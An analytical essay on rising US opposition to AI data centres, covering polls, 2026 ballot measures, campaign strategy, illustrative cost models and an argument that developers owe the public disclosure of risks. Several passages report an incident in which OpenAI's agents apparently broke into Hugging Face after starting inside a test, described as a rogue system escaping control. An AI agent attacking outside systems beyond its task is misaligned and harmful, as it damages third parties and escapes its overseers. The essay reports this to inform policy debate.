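Organised opposition to AI in the United States has mostly targeted data centres, the buildings that hold the computers that run it. Virginia has hundreds of them, many in a cluster outside Washington, D.C. The share of the state's registered voters who said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69% in March 2023 to 35% in March 2026.

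### How fast opinion moved

The two Virginia figures can be compared fairly because the Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School asked the same question of the same kind of sample both times. The pollsters interviewed 1,002 voters for the first poll (Washington Post-Schar School, 2023) and 1,101 for the second (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*). The margins of error are about three points, far too small to explain a 34-point fall. Among Democrats, comfort fell by 44 points, to 28%.

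Research on wind farms finds that support follows a U-curve, with its low point at the planning stage. If data centres followed the same curve, Virginians should have been among the first to get used to them. But pollsters asked about a new data centre, and developers kept proposing more. A place that always has another project on the way may never get past the planning stage.

Few national pollsters have asked the same question more than once. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports two surveys about four months apart, with questions about both local data centres and AI in general. Heatmap's polls go back to 2025, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC have asked about AI's environmental impact in successive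 years, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

| Source | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halper and colleagues | Comfortable with a new data centre in their community (Virginia) | 69% (March 2023) | 35% (March 2026) |
| TechRadar, on Heatmap's polls | Strongly support one nearby | 13% (2025) | 4% (August 2026) |
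| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new ones in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Boston 25 News | Highly concerned about AI's environmental impact | 41% (2025) | 53% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

Comparing different pollsters' results would give a misleading trend. In early March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their area (48% strongly) and 27% were in favour, leaving 2% for all other answers. Annenberg's survey, which ended the same month, found only 49% opposed, but it let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and about 30% either did so or gave no opinion. Gallup published its result in May, so a reader comparing the two could wrongly conclude that opposition had risen 22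 points in two months. Gallup has no trend of its own because it had not asked the question before (The Washington Times, 2026).

Offering people a compromise makes even more difference. In July, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from ARI, a group that campaigns on AI policy, asked 2,202 registered voters to choose one of three statements. Only 14% said communities should support data centres, 29% said communities should limit them, and 42% chose the middle statement, that data centres bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Many people who oppose data centres when given no middle option might therefore accept one on strict conditions.

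Support for data centres also seems to depend on whether the question is about people's own area, at least among Republicans. In early September the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether they supported building data centres for AI in the United States. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 61% opposed it and 34% supported it. Among people who had voted Republican in 2024, 49% were in favour and 47% were against. But when Annenberg asked about people's own areas, 54% of Republicans were opposed. Large majorities of Democrats were opposed in both surveys.

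General opinion of AI had already worsened before Annenberg's surveys. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, even though more were using it. Seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

People in other countries also oppose AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) mentions temporary halts to data-centre construction in Thailand and in Hamilton, Canada, and protests against AI in India, France and the United Kingdom. In Amsterdam, activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction. A list of incidents can't show which country is most hostile. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that wanting rules for AI is not distinctively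 American, though it leaves open whether opposition to data centres is.

### What turned people against data centres

Siena also asked people what worried them most. The most common answers were water use or the environment (32%), effects on local communities and resources (21%), and general distrust or dislike of AI (18%). Gallup's respondents gave similar answers. Half of those concerned about a data centre in their area mentioned the drain on resources, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

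Pollsters disagree about how much electricity bills contribute to opposition to data centres. Mike Greenfield of Embold Research, whose 2026 survey found 71% opposed to a data centre near them, told Pluribus News that the opposition was "mostly about energy costs". But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes an April Harvard poll which suggested that people cared more about what a data centre might do to life in their community. In Virginia, 57% of voters blamed data centres for higher home energy bills, and 59% blamed them for harm to the local environment. People might make these complaints about any large industrial site nearby.

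Luccioni and LaCroix attribute the backlash against data centres to the strain that rapid building has put on power grids and water supplies. They also call the public's fear of AI a "moral panic", out of proportion to the actual harm, and say that the heads of the leading laboratories cultivate it because a warning that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power. Their argument would therefore only partly support a developer who suspects that complaints about water are a cover for fear of AI, and that laboratories and safety advocates are to blame for that fear.

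Annenberg's surveys are the best evidence on this point. If new warnings about AI had caused the 12-point rise in local opposition, people should also have become more pessimistic about AI, and they did not. The best-known warnings also came too late to have caused the rise. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July 2026, the day before OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and eight weeks before Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development.

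People who used AI often were less pessimistic about it than non-users, but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of those who had not used it. Opposition to a data centre in their area was 60% among the heavy users and 64% among the non-users. If dislike of AI were the main reason for opposing data centres, the gap in opposition should be much wider.

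Many Americans also knew little about the companies giving the warnings. In a December 2025 survey for Climate Power (2026), an environmental advocacy group, 79% had not heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion of it, and 35% said the same of OpenAI. This is weaker evidence, because someone can hear that AI may take her job without remembering which company's executive said so.

The warnings may still have contributed earlier. By the spring of 2026, about twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country as expected it to help. People who already feel that way have little reason to put up with noise and construction for AI's sake. Eric Eve, who advises companies on relations with local communities, told the Washington Post that people were uneasy partly because technology leaders said AI would automate many jobs. In Siena's poll, another 10% named AI regulation as their main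 concern, so over a quarter of the answers were about AI itself. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found a link between voters' views of AI and their views of data centres.

People's stated reasons for opposing data centres are not always their real ones. Residents who speak at zoning hearings soon learn that officials can act on a complaint about water but not on one about superintelligence, and they may cite water to pollsters too. Still, fear of AI is unlikely to have been the main cause, because opposition to data centres rose quickly while fear of AI did not. It is more likely that people objected to the buildings and that their existing dislike of AI made them quicker to do so.

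Opposition extended beyond people who lived near data centres. Comfort with data centres fell throughout Virginia, including in regions far from the main cluster. A research brief from Climate Power (2026) found that in January 2026, two-thirds of Americans had heard at least a little about AI data centres being built in the country, but only 45% had heard of any in their own community. Many must have formed their opinion from the news or their electricity bills. That would fit Mazur's idea that coverage makes people cautious, although protests were also generating coverage.

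Party loyalty probably contributed to the opposition. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact in 2026, up from about half in 2025, and they accounted for much of the national increase. President Trump's loud promotion of data centres probably made Democrats less receptive to them. But party loyalty doesn't explain why most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby.

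### What opponents did

Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, counted nearly 400 local groups fighting data centres by the spring of 2026, twice as many as a year before. National organisations had joined them, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Sierra Club, an environmental group. According to McAdam, established organisations like these make a campaign much easier to mount.

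Data Center Watch counted at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. The count combines cancelled projects with delayed ones and omits the total number proposed, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely its own project is to be stopped. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch said that developers used to treat opposition as a possibility but "now it is something you have to count on". One of the largest disputes was over a 1,700-acre campus with room for 37 data centres, next to the Manassas battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. The county defended the necessary zoning changes in court for years, then gave up in the spring of 2026.

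Governments also restricted data centres, and TechRadar reported more than 530 local restrictions by the late summer of 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an order on 14 July that paused state environmental permits for up to a year while officials studied the effects of data centres. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), the pause covered only discretionary permits and exempted applications already accepted as complete. Texas also paused permits for large data centres. MultiState reported that Maine's legislature voted to halt construction of new data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

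Politicians who campaign against data centres don't always oppose them once in office. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described how Abigail Spanberger made data centres' energy demands an issue in her campaign for governor of Virginia. She won in November 2025. By the following spring she was resisting calls to cut data centres' tax breaks, because she wanted to know how much revenue the state might lose and whether it would be breaking contracts.

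### The votes of November 2026

Some cities voted on data centres before the November elections. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reported that residents of Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% in June to ban them, even though at least one project was almost ready to build. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters voted to require their approval before the city creates large tax-incentive districts. The measure was about subsidies, but Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) listed it among that spring's data-centre votes.

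On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review process for certain industrial projects. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) put the total vote against data-centre development at 77%. In Joliet, Illinois, where residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, the share was nearly 80%.

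Many of these measures restricted data centres without banning them. A common one, especially in the Midwest, capped a site's electrical demand at 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not the enormous ones that AI companies want. Some imposed 180-day moratoria. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported in its headline that all ten states had voted to ban data centres, but the article counted at least six localities that had specifically voted for a ban.

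The result is also weaker evidence about the rest of the country than it seems. Citizens had proposed more than half of the measures, presumably where they expected to win. Other campaigns failed before anyone could vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not put a data centre's tax incentives to a referendum. In Ohio, a proposed statewide limit needed 413,487 signatures and did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

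Even so, the opponents were not outmatched where votes took place. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claimed that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1. The group had an interest in looking like the underdog, but if the figure is roughly right, the companies gained very little from their spending.

### An issue few voters put first

Opposition to data centres was widespread in 2026, but the issue was a low priority for voters. Siena found that they gave more weight to economic and foreign policy. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

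More than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote, but the question let them call several things major. Nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was at least a major factor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). CBS News's own analysis (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Safety advocates would be mistaken to read the Democrats' victory as an instruction to regulate AI.

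A similar caution applies to a Quinnipiac poll from the autumn, in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported that these voters included Republicans as well as Democrats. Respondents did not have to choose between guardrails and other priorities, such as lower grocery prices, as they might in an election.

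Low salience protects politicians more than it protects projects. A voter who ranks data centres tenth among her concerns may ignore them when she chooses a senator. But if her town puts a data centre on the ballot, she can vote against it without compromising on the other nine. A small number of people who care a great deal may be enough to get the question on the ballot. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a $6 billion project needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum on its rezoning.

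The two kinds of concern also overlap. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said that utility bills and data centres came up on almost every doorstep. A voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill might tell a pollster that the cost of living is her main concern. Politicians seem to have noticed these concerns. In Pennsylvania, where six in ten likely voters opposed building AI data centres, both candidates for governor had shifted their positions by August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

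### Forty-three disputes over AI

Comparing disputes over data centres with other disputes over AI may help explain why data centre opponents have done so well. Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", added cases from two earlier studies and from the news, and narrowed the list from 87 candidates to 43. They excluded manifestos and online arguments that made no demand of anyone in particular. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half.

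Pi and colleagues sorted the responses of companies and public bodies into six kinds:

- They denied responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own mistakes.
- They denied or played down the harm. The self-driving car company Cruise at first left out of its report to regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.
- They tried to stop people from challenging them. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, argued unsuccessfully that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a company in New York.
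- They defended the system. As prime minister, Boris Johnson called the grades that an algorithm gave British school-leavers in 2020 "robust".
- They kept information secret, through trade-secret claims or non-disclosure agreements.
- They made small concessions or delayed. Amazon appealed against a fine and continued the disputed practice in the meantime.

Challengers did best when the harm was tangible and they could show who had caused it. British students could see their grades, and everyone knew which algorithm had produced them. The government withdrew the grades within days and used teachers' assessments instead. Three other cases of immediate, attributable harm also ended within a year, including one in which Stanford University's algorithm allocated COVID-19 vaccines badly. By contrast, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development did not achieve one. Its signatories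 feared a future harm and wanted an entire industry to act against its commercial interests.

That comparison suggests two explanations for the quick successes, visible harm and an easy alternative. The British government could easily give in because teachers' assessments were ready to use, whereas the AI companies had no comparable substitute for their whole business. Since the quick successes had both, it is unclear from them which mattered more. Google's experience suggests that visible harm is not always necessary. Its employees, who had not been harmed themselves, persuaded it on ethical grounds to abandon Project Maven, a military contract. They later failed to end Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government whose terms prevented Google from withdrawing. Google's freedom to withdraw seems to explain the difference.

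Pi and colleagues also found that early in a dispute, challengers most need to be able to show who caused the harm. Once they have won a ruling or a promise, they most need someone who can enforce it. The researchers already knew how most of the disputes had ended, so the pattern is a better guide to what to look for than to a challenger's chances of success.

A data centre is easy to oppose in nearly every way. It has an address and an owner, residents can hear it or see its effect on their bills, and a local authority can refuse to approve it. The company can also build somewhere else fairly cheaply.

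### Stopping a building or slowing a model

Residents who oppose a data centre win if it moves to another county, but the move may achieve nothing for safety advocates who want AI development to slow down. Whether the November votes restrained the development of more capable models depends on how much computing power the companies lost in total.

Local opposition seems to have had little effect on AI companies' computing capacity so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts were due to come online by 2027. It gives no source for these figures, and they are hard to reconcile with the 48 projects that Data Center Watch counted for 2025 alone. Part of the difference may be that protests or a lawsuit can stop a project without a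 ban. If 2.3 gigawatts is about right, the loss is roughly 6% of the planned increase. If computing capacity doubles every year, having 6% less of it would set a company back by about a month.

Local limits mostly apply to future projects. State law often protects developers who already have approvals, and The National Law Review advised its readers to secure theirs. It also noted that existing data centres become more valuable when new ones are harder to build, because they face less competition and can charge higher rents. Opposition may therefore enrich the companies that built first. Advocates would have reason to regret this if the least careful of those companies also has the most data centres.

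Companies are adapting as well. Most existing data centres are in urban areas, but developers plan to build most new ones in the countryside. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects faced delays. Some of these would fit under the 25-megawatt caps that voters approved in November. However, matching a single gigawatt campus would take 40 sites at the cap, and training one model across them would be harder than training it in one building. A company might instead use the small sites to serve customers and free its large ones for training. The caps would then inconvenience its engineers but do little to slow its next model.

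Opposition could still become a constraint if enough places refuse at the same time. If one county refuses, a developer can build in another, but it has fewer options if several large states pause permits together and power is already scarce elsewhere. It might then build abroad, if it finds a country with enough electricity and a willing government, or have to choose between training new models and serving paying customers. New York's pause lasts at most a year and exempts completed applications, so it does not force developers to make that choice.

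Residents and safety advocates may also disagree about the terms of a settlement. A company could offer to pay for its own power supply, recycle its water and build further from houses. Many of the voters who chose ARI's middle statement might accept, since they wanted stronger rules rather than an end to construction. The company could then build its data centre with local consent and train any model there.

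## Working out when outreach stops paying

Blocking a data centre may gain an advocate nothing, so the number of people she moves to act is a poor measure of her success. She also needs to know what they will ask for, how much difference they can make by the time they act, and whom they will provoke. A small model can separate these factors and show how the value of outreach changes over time. The numbers in the advocate's model, and in the developer's model that follows it, are illustrative.

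### An advocate's sum

Suppose an advocate wants one particular measure, such as a legal limit on training advanced models. The net value of her campaign is

net value = N × [d × G − (1 − d) × H] − B

N is the number of people the campaign moves to act. A share of them, d, press for the measure she wants, and each does an amount of good, G, her leverage. The others press for something else or discredit the cause, and each does an amount of harm, H. B is the counter-reaction, such as the lobbying AI companies pay for once the campaign has alarmed them.

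H has to be an average, because most of the people it counts do very little harm and a few do a great deal. A resident who only wants a data centre moved may let legislators pass a rule about water and consider AI dealt with. *AI populism's warning shots* describes how Ron Gibson, a local councilman in Indiana, woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" after he approved a project.

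In the table, d is 60% and H is 0.5 throughout.

| Situation | N | G | B | Net value | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | +300 | 40% |
| Late | 1,000 | 0.4 | 300 | −260 | 89% |
| Late, after an incident | 10,000 | 0.4 | 300 | +100 | 59% |

Early on, 600 people do 600 units of good and 400 people do 200 units of harm. The counter-reaction does another 100 units of harm, which leaves a net gain of 300. Later, the same 600 people do only 240 units of good, the other 400 still do 200 units of harm, and the counter-reaction grows to 300, so the result is a net loss of 260.

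In this example, the loss of leverage matters more than the stronger counter-reaction. The campaign would be worth −60 if G fell to 0.4 and B stayed at 100, but +100 if B rose to 300 and G stayed at 1.

To find the break-even d, set the net value to zero and divide by N, which gives d × G − (1 − d) × H = B/N. Collecting the terms in d gives

break-even d = (H + B/N) / (G + H)

For the early campaign, the break-even share is 0.6 divided by 1.5, or 40%. Because N appears only in B/N, a larger campaign lowers the break-even only by spreading the counter-reaction over more people. However many people join, d has to exceed H/(G + H), which is 33% for the early campaign and 56% for the late one. If d is below that level, adding people makes things worse.

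So the sign of the result tends to depend on B when a campaign is small and on d when it is large. With the late numbers, each person adds only 0.04 on average, so the advocate needs 7,500 people to offset a counter-reaction of 300. An incident that brings in 10,000 people gives her a net gain of 100. But if the newcomers care less about her measure and d slips from 60% to 55%, the result falls to −350. The example also assumes that companies lobby no harder against 10,000 people than against 1,000. If B rose to 400, the gain would disappear.

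An advocate can't work out d from an opinion poll, because d depends on what people's efforts lead to as well as on what they want. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan in November 2026 after centring his campaign on opposition to local data centres, and also called for a pause in AI development. If he votes for the pause, a volunteer who knocked on doors for him because she disliked the noise from data centres counts towards d.

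Advocates can also try to raise d by connecting people's complaints to a remedy. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a story that begins with present problems such as jobs and data centres, moves on to the Hugging Face attack and then to catastrophe, and ends with specific laws, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Engagious found that this story appealed to men and women of both ideologies. The test measured reactions to messages, though, and people who like the story may still campaign about water rather than for those laws.

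### Why leverage may fall

The fall in G from 1 to 0.4 needs defending, since a project near completion gives outsiders more to object to. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He works for MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, so he has a reason to stress urgency, but the mechanisms he describes don't depend on his motives.

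One mechanism is dependence. As the economy, the armed forces and people's daily lives come to rely on AI, restricting it would cause more visible disruption, even if carrying on is more dangerous. A legislator who votes for restrictions today mostly annoys companies and investors. Once hospitals and banks have rebuilt their work around AI, she will annoy patients and account holders too. AI companies will probably also have more money for lobbying, and may use their own systems to persuade the public. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet have no workable alternative to it.

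This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, and an advocate can partly avoid it by choosing what to ask for. Barnett would ban training more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones, so a hospital would lose nothing it already had. But investors who had paid for data centres expecting better models would lose a lot, and they would be among the best organised people in the debate.

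Leverage can also fall for a technical reason, even if public opinion doesn't change. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The House superintelligence bill sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At the slowest of those rates, developers could match a model that just reaches the threshold today with about a ninth of the computing in two years, and the bill would not cover the new model. The same law would therefore restrict less if a campaign took two years longer to win it.

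A limit on training does even less once someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett points out that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the model takes only a few, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

He is judging what could happen and did not measure anyone's leverage. He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, the companies' influence as reversible, and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. He also accepts that job losses or criminal misuse could turn the public against AI and make restrictions easier to pass.

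Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return before passing it, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty affects the advocate's calculation. She can't wait for proof that she is about to lose her leverage, but she can't show that she has already lost it either, so she would be rash to stop speaking based on a guess that G had reached 0.4.

G may also have been small from the start. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, yet federal policy kept removing barriers for the industry, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* observes. If early leverage was also 0.4, the early campaign in the table would have been worth −60.

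### Why an incident may raise it

Accidents often come late, when the technology is powerful enough to cause them, and they may give each active person more leverage than ever before. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a crisis forces governments to decide quickly and weakens whoever has been blocking a decision. After the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had prevented. Wilkinson and colleagues add that such openings are brief and help most where institutions and draft agreements already exist.

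If that is right, the third row of the table underestimates the campaign's value, because it raises N but not G. If the incident also doubled G to 0.8, the campaign would be worth +2,500 instead of +100.

Congress did react quickly in 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems in an emergency. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill also covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not apply to the attack that prompted it, which began inside a test.

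Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is better evidence that one person can matter late in a project. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that the resignation was the main motive for talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill between Senators Amy Klobuchar, John Thune and Ted Cruz, who had earlier attacked AI regulation. The report relied on unnamed sources, and talks are a long way from a law. Coxon was also an insider, so people had reason to think he knew something. Someone carrying a placard outside Anthropic that week probably had far less leverage, a difference that an average G hides.

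*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that incidents help at all. It models two competitors racing to build AGI, where a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. A frightening incident makes both think a disaster would be worse, but the added harm is the same whether they lead or follow, so it doesn't reduce the pressure to be first. If each thinks itself more careful than the other, the incident can even speed up the race.

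The model describes competitors whom nobody else restrains. Under it, an incident would matter if it led to new liability rules, because these would change what the competitors stand to gain. Advocates' campaigns aim for roughly that kind of change, so the model is a better argument against waiting for an incident than against using one to campaign.

Incidents can also bring in people who want the opposite of what the advocate wants. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans demanded faster research, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. Someone who learns that AI agents can break into a company may conclude that her country needs more of them than China has. A Lawfare writer noted that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach doubled as a product demonstration.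 Others may be reassured because nobody died. One commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compared them to people who cite the near misses of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was never likely.

All of these reactions lower d, or raise H, just when N jumps. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* therefore advises advocates to publicise the incidents that best fit the measure they want. That should raise d, though an advocate who publicises only those incidents will mislead the public about the risk.

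### A developer's sum

A developer deciding whether to disclose its project has different costs to compare. Let D be the cost of disclosing it now, in delay, legal fees and concessions to opponents. If the developer stays quiet and the secret gets out, it pays D anyway, plus a surcharge, S, because people are angry about the silence. If the chance of a leak before completion is p, silence costs p × (D + S) on average. It is cheaper than disclosure only if

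p < D / (D + S)

With D = 100 and S = 150, the limit is 100 divided by 250, or 40%. If the secret has a 3% chance of leaking each month, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.97^12, or about 69%, so the chance of a leak is about 31%.

| Months to completion | Chance of a leak | Average cost of silence | Cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 42 | 100 |
| 12 | 31% | 77 | 100 |
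| 17 | 40% | 101 | 100 |
| 24 | 52% | 130 | 100 |

On these numbers, a group two years from completion should disclose and a group one year away should keep quiet, only because the secret has less time to leak. If a group that should have disclosed at 24 months waits a year and the secret doesn't leak, silence becomes the better choice.

Research on accounting fraud gives a rough idea of how large S can be. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 firms that American regulators had acted against for misrepresenting their finances. For every dollar by which a firm had falsely inflated its value, it lost that dollar when exposed, plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 was from lost reputation, according to the University of Washington. If D is the dollar and S is the $3.08, the limit falls to about 25%, and at 3% a month a secret reaches it in nine months.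 These firms had lied to their investors, so S might be smaller for a developer that has only stayed silent.

The 3% is harder to defend. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated how often insiders leak secrets from three cases that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a scandal over the FBI's forensic tests. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 leaks per million insiders per year. In his model, a 3% monthly risk of a leak would take about 1,900 insiders at the highest rate and over 110,000 at the lowest. Even at the highest rate, a team of 200 would have only a 9% chance of a leak in two years, so staying silent would seem to carry very little risk.

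Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made secrets look easier to keep. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as insiders, though most of them probably knew nothing about it. But he could only use secrets that had been exposed, which makes secrets look harder to keep. His model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which may be reasonable for AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers such research harder to detect than its historical counterparts, because only chips and data centres are conspicuous and the research needs relatively few chips. The omission is a problem, though, if a developer's agents break into somebody else's computers, because the owners may notice.

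A constant monthly risk is also a simplification, because more people usually learn about a project as it nears completion, and what they learn may alarm them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers in its sample had acted for apparently moral reasons. The sample came from lists of notable cases, so it leaves out everyone who kept quiet, but the finding suggests that a leak is more likely when insiders think the project is dangerous. If the monthly risk doubled to 6% for the last six months of a year, the chance of a leak over the year would rise from 31% to 43%. That is above the 40% limit, so silence would no longer be the better choice.

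### What the developer leaves out

The developer's calculation includes only its own losses. Suppose outsiders would have noticed a flaw in the system, and the secrecy does them 34 units of harm on average. Adding that to the developer's own losses makes the total loss from a year of silence equal to the loss from disclosure. A 1% chance of a mistake that does 3,400 units of harm would produce that average. That is 34 times the loss from disclosure, a very low estimate of the harm from a machine that some of its builders think could kill everyone.

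A fall in share price would not reliably make the developer bear these costs. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* summarises a study of 478 violations, in which the first news of an allegation cut a firm's share value by 1.69% on average, a loss that a company can recover from more easily than a river can recover from being poisoned.

The sum is also at its worst as a guide to the most dangerous projects, because a developer who follows it will be most secretive when outsiders most need to know. The more reason the public has to object, the larger D is, and a larger D raises the limit. If D were 1,000 and S stayed at 150, silence would be the better choice under the sum unless the chance of a leak exceeded 87%. At 3% a month, reaching that level would take more than five years.

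Laws can change these figures. Anthropic's draft federal bill would make the largest developers publish reports on new models, report major safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If competitors also had to disclose, D would probably fall, because a developer would no longer be the only target. Penalties would raise S. With D at 50 and S at 300, the limit would be 14%, and silence would be the better choice only in about the last five months. Protecting whistleblowers would raise the monthly risk and shorten that period further. The bill is an early private draft, and Anthropic would be among the companies it regulated.

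D might even be negative if openness attracted enough recruits and goodwill. A developer advised only by its lawyers may not consider that possibility.

### What people at risk are owed

The discussion so far has treated disclosure as a means to an end for both the advocate and the developer. One can also argue that people exposed to a serious risk are owed the facts about it, even if disclosure serves neither side's goals. A surgeon may be sure that an operation will help his patient and that she would refuse it if she knew the risks. He still has to tell her about them, because the decision is hers.

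Applied to AI, the argument is that anyone who exposes other people to a serious danger without asking them owes them the information they need to protect themselves or object. Leading developers accept that their work may be dangerous to everyone, and often only they know how far it has got or what has gone wrong. So they owe the public those facts. They can't justify silence by saying that people would object, because people need the facts partly so that they can object.

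A patient can refuse her own operation, but no member of the public can refuse AI on everyone's behalf, so the argument supports a duty to inform rather than a veto. *The Right to AI* (2025) goes further and proposes a "power right", under which people would help set the aims and risk limits of AI systems. Someone could reject that proposal as unworkable and still think the public should be informed.

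People can also use the facts for purposes other than opposition. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, wrote in Fortune that it was an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like the Hugging Face attack and that the best engineers still did not know how to prevent one. As Kahn and Forlini (2026) point out in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years and people had often dismissed their warnings. The same warning, stated plainly by the companies, would have been harder to dismiss, and Hugging Face might have used it to strengthen its defences.

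One objection is that some facts are dangerous to publish. A full account of how an agent broke into a company would help criminals do the same. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) addresses a similar problem, that people who knew how to copy a conscious system could mistreat it. It recommends sharing findings with the public by default but withholding the full technical details. That approach works here in most cases, because people can learn whether a system has escaped its developer's control without seeing the code it used.

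Disclosing some facts would both warn the public of a danger and help competitors. If a developer announced "We have built a machine that can do AI research without us," every competitor would learn that it can be done. A developer might reasonably inform a regulator first and the public some weeks later, much as people who find a security flaw in widely used software often warn its maker before they publish. But someone other than the developer should set an end date for the delay, or the developer will end up withholding anything embarrassing as "dangerous information."

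The other objection is that people may panic. Wilkinson and colleagues want officials to prepare explanations of an AI crisis that build support for a response without causing panic or spreading misinformation. The shots at Gibson's home show that angry people can be dangerous. Telling people honestly that everyone may die, when nobody can do anything about it, could hurt people without protecting anyone.

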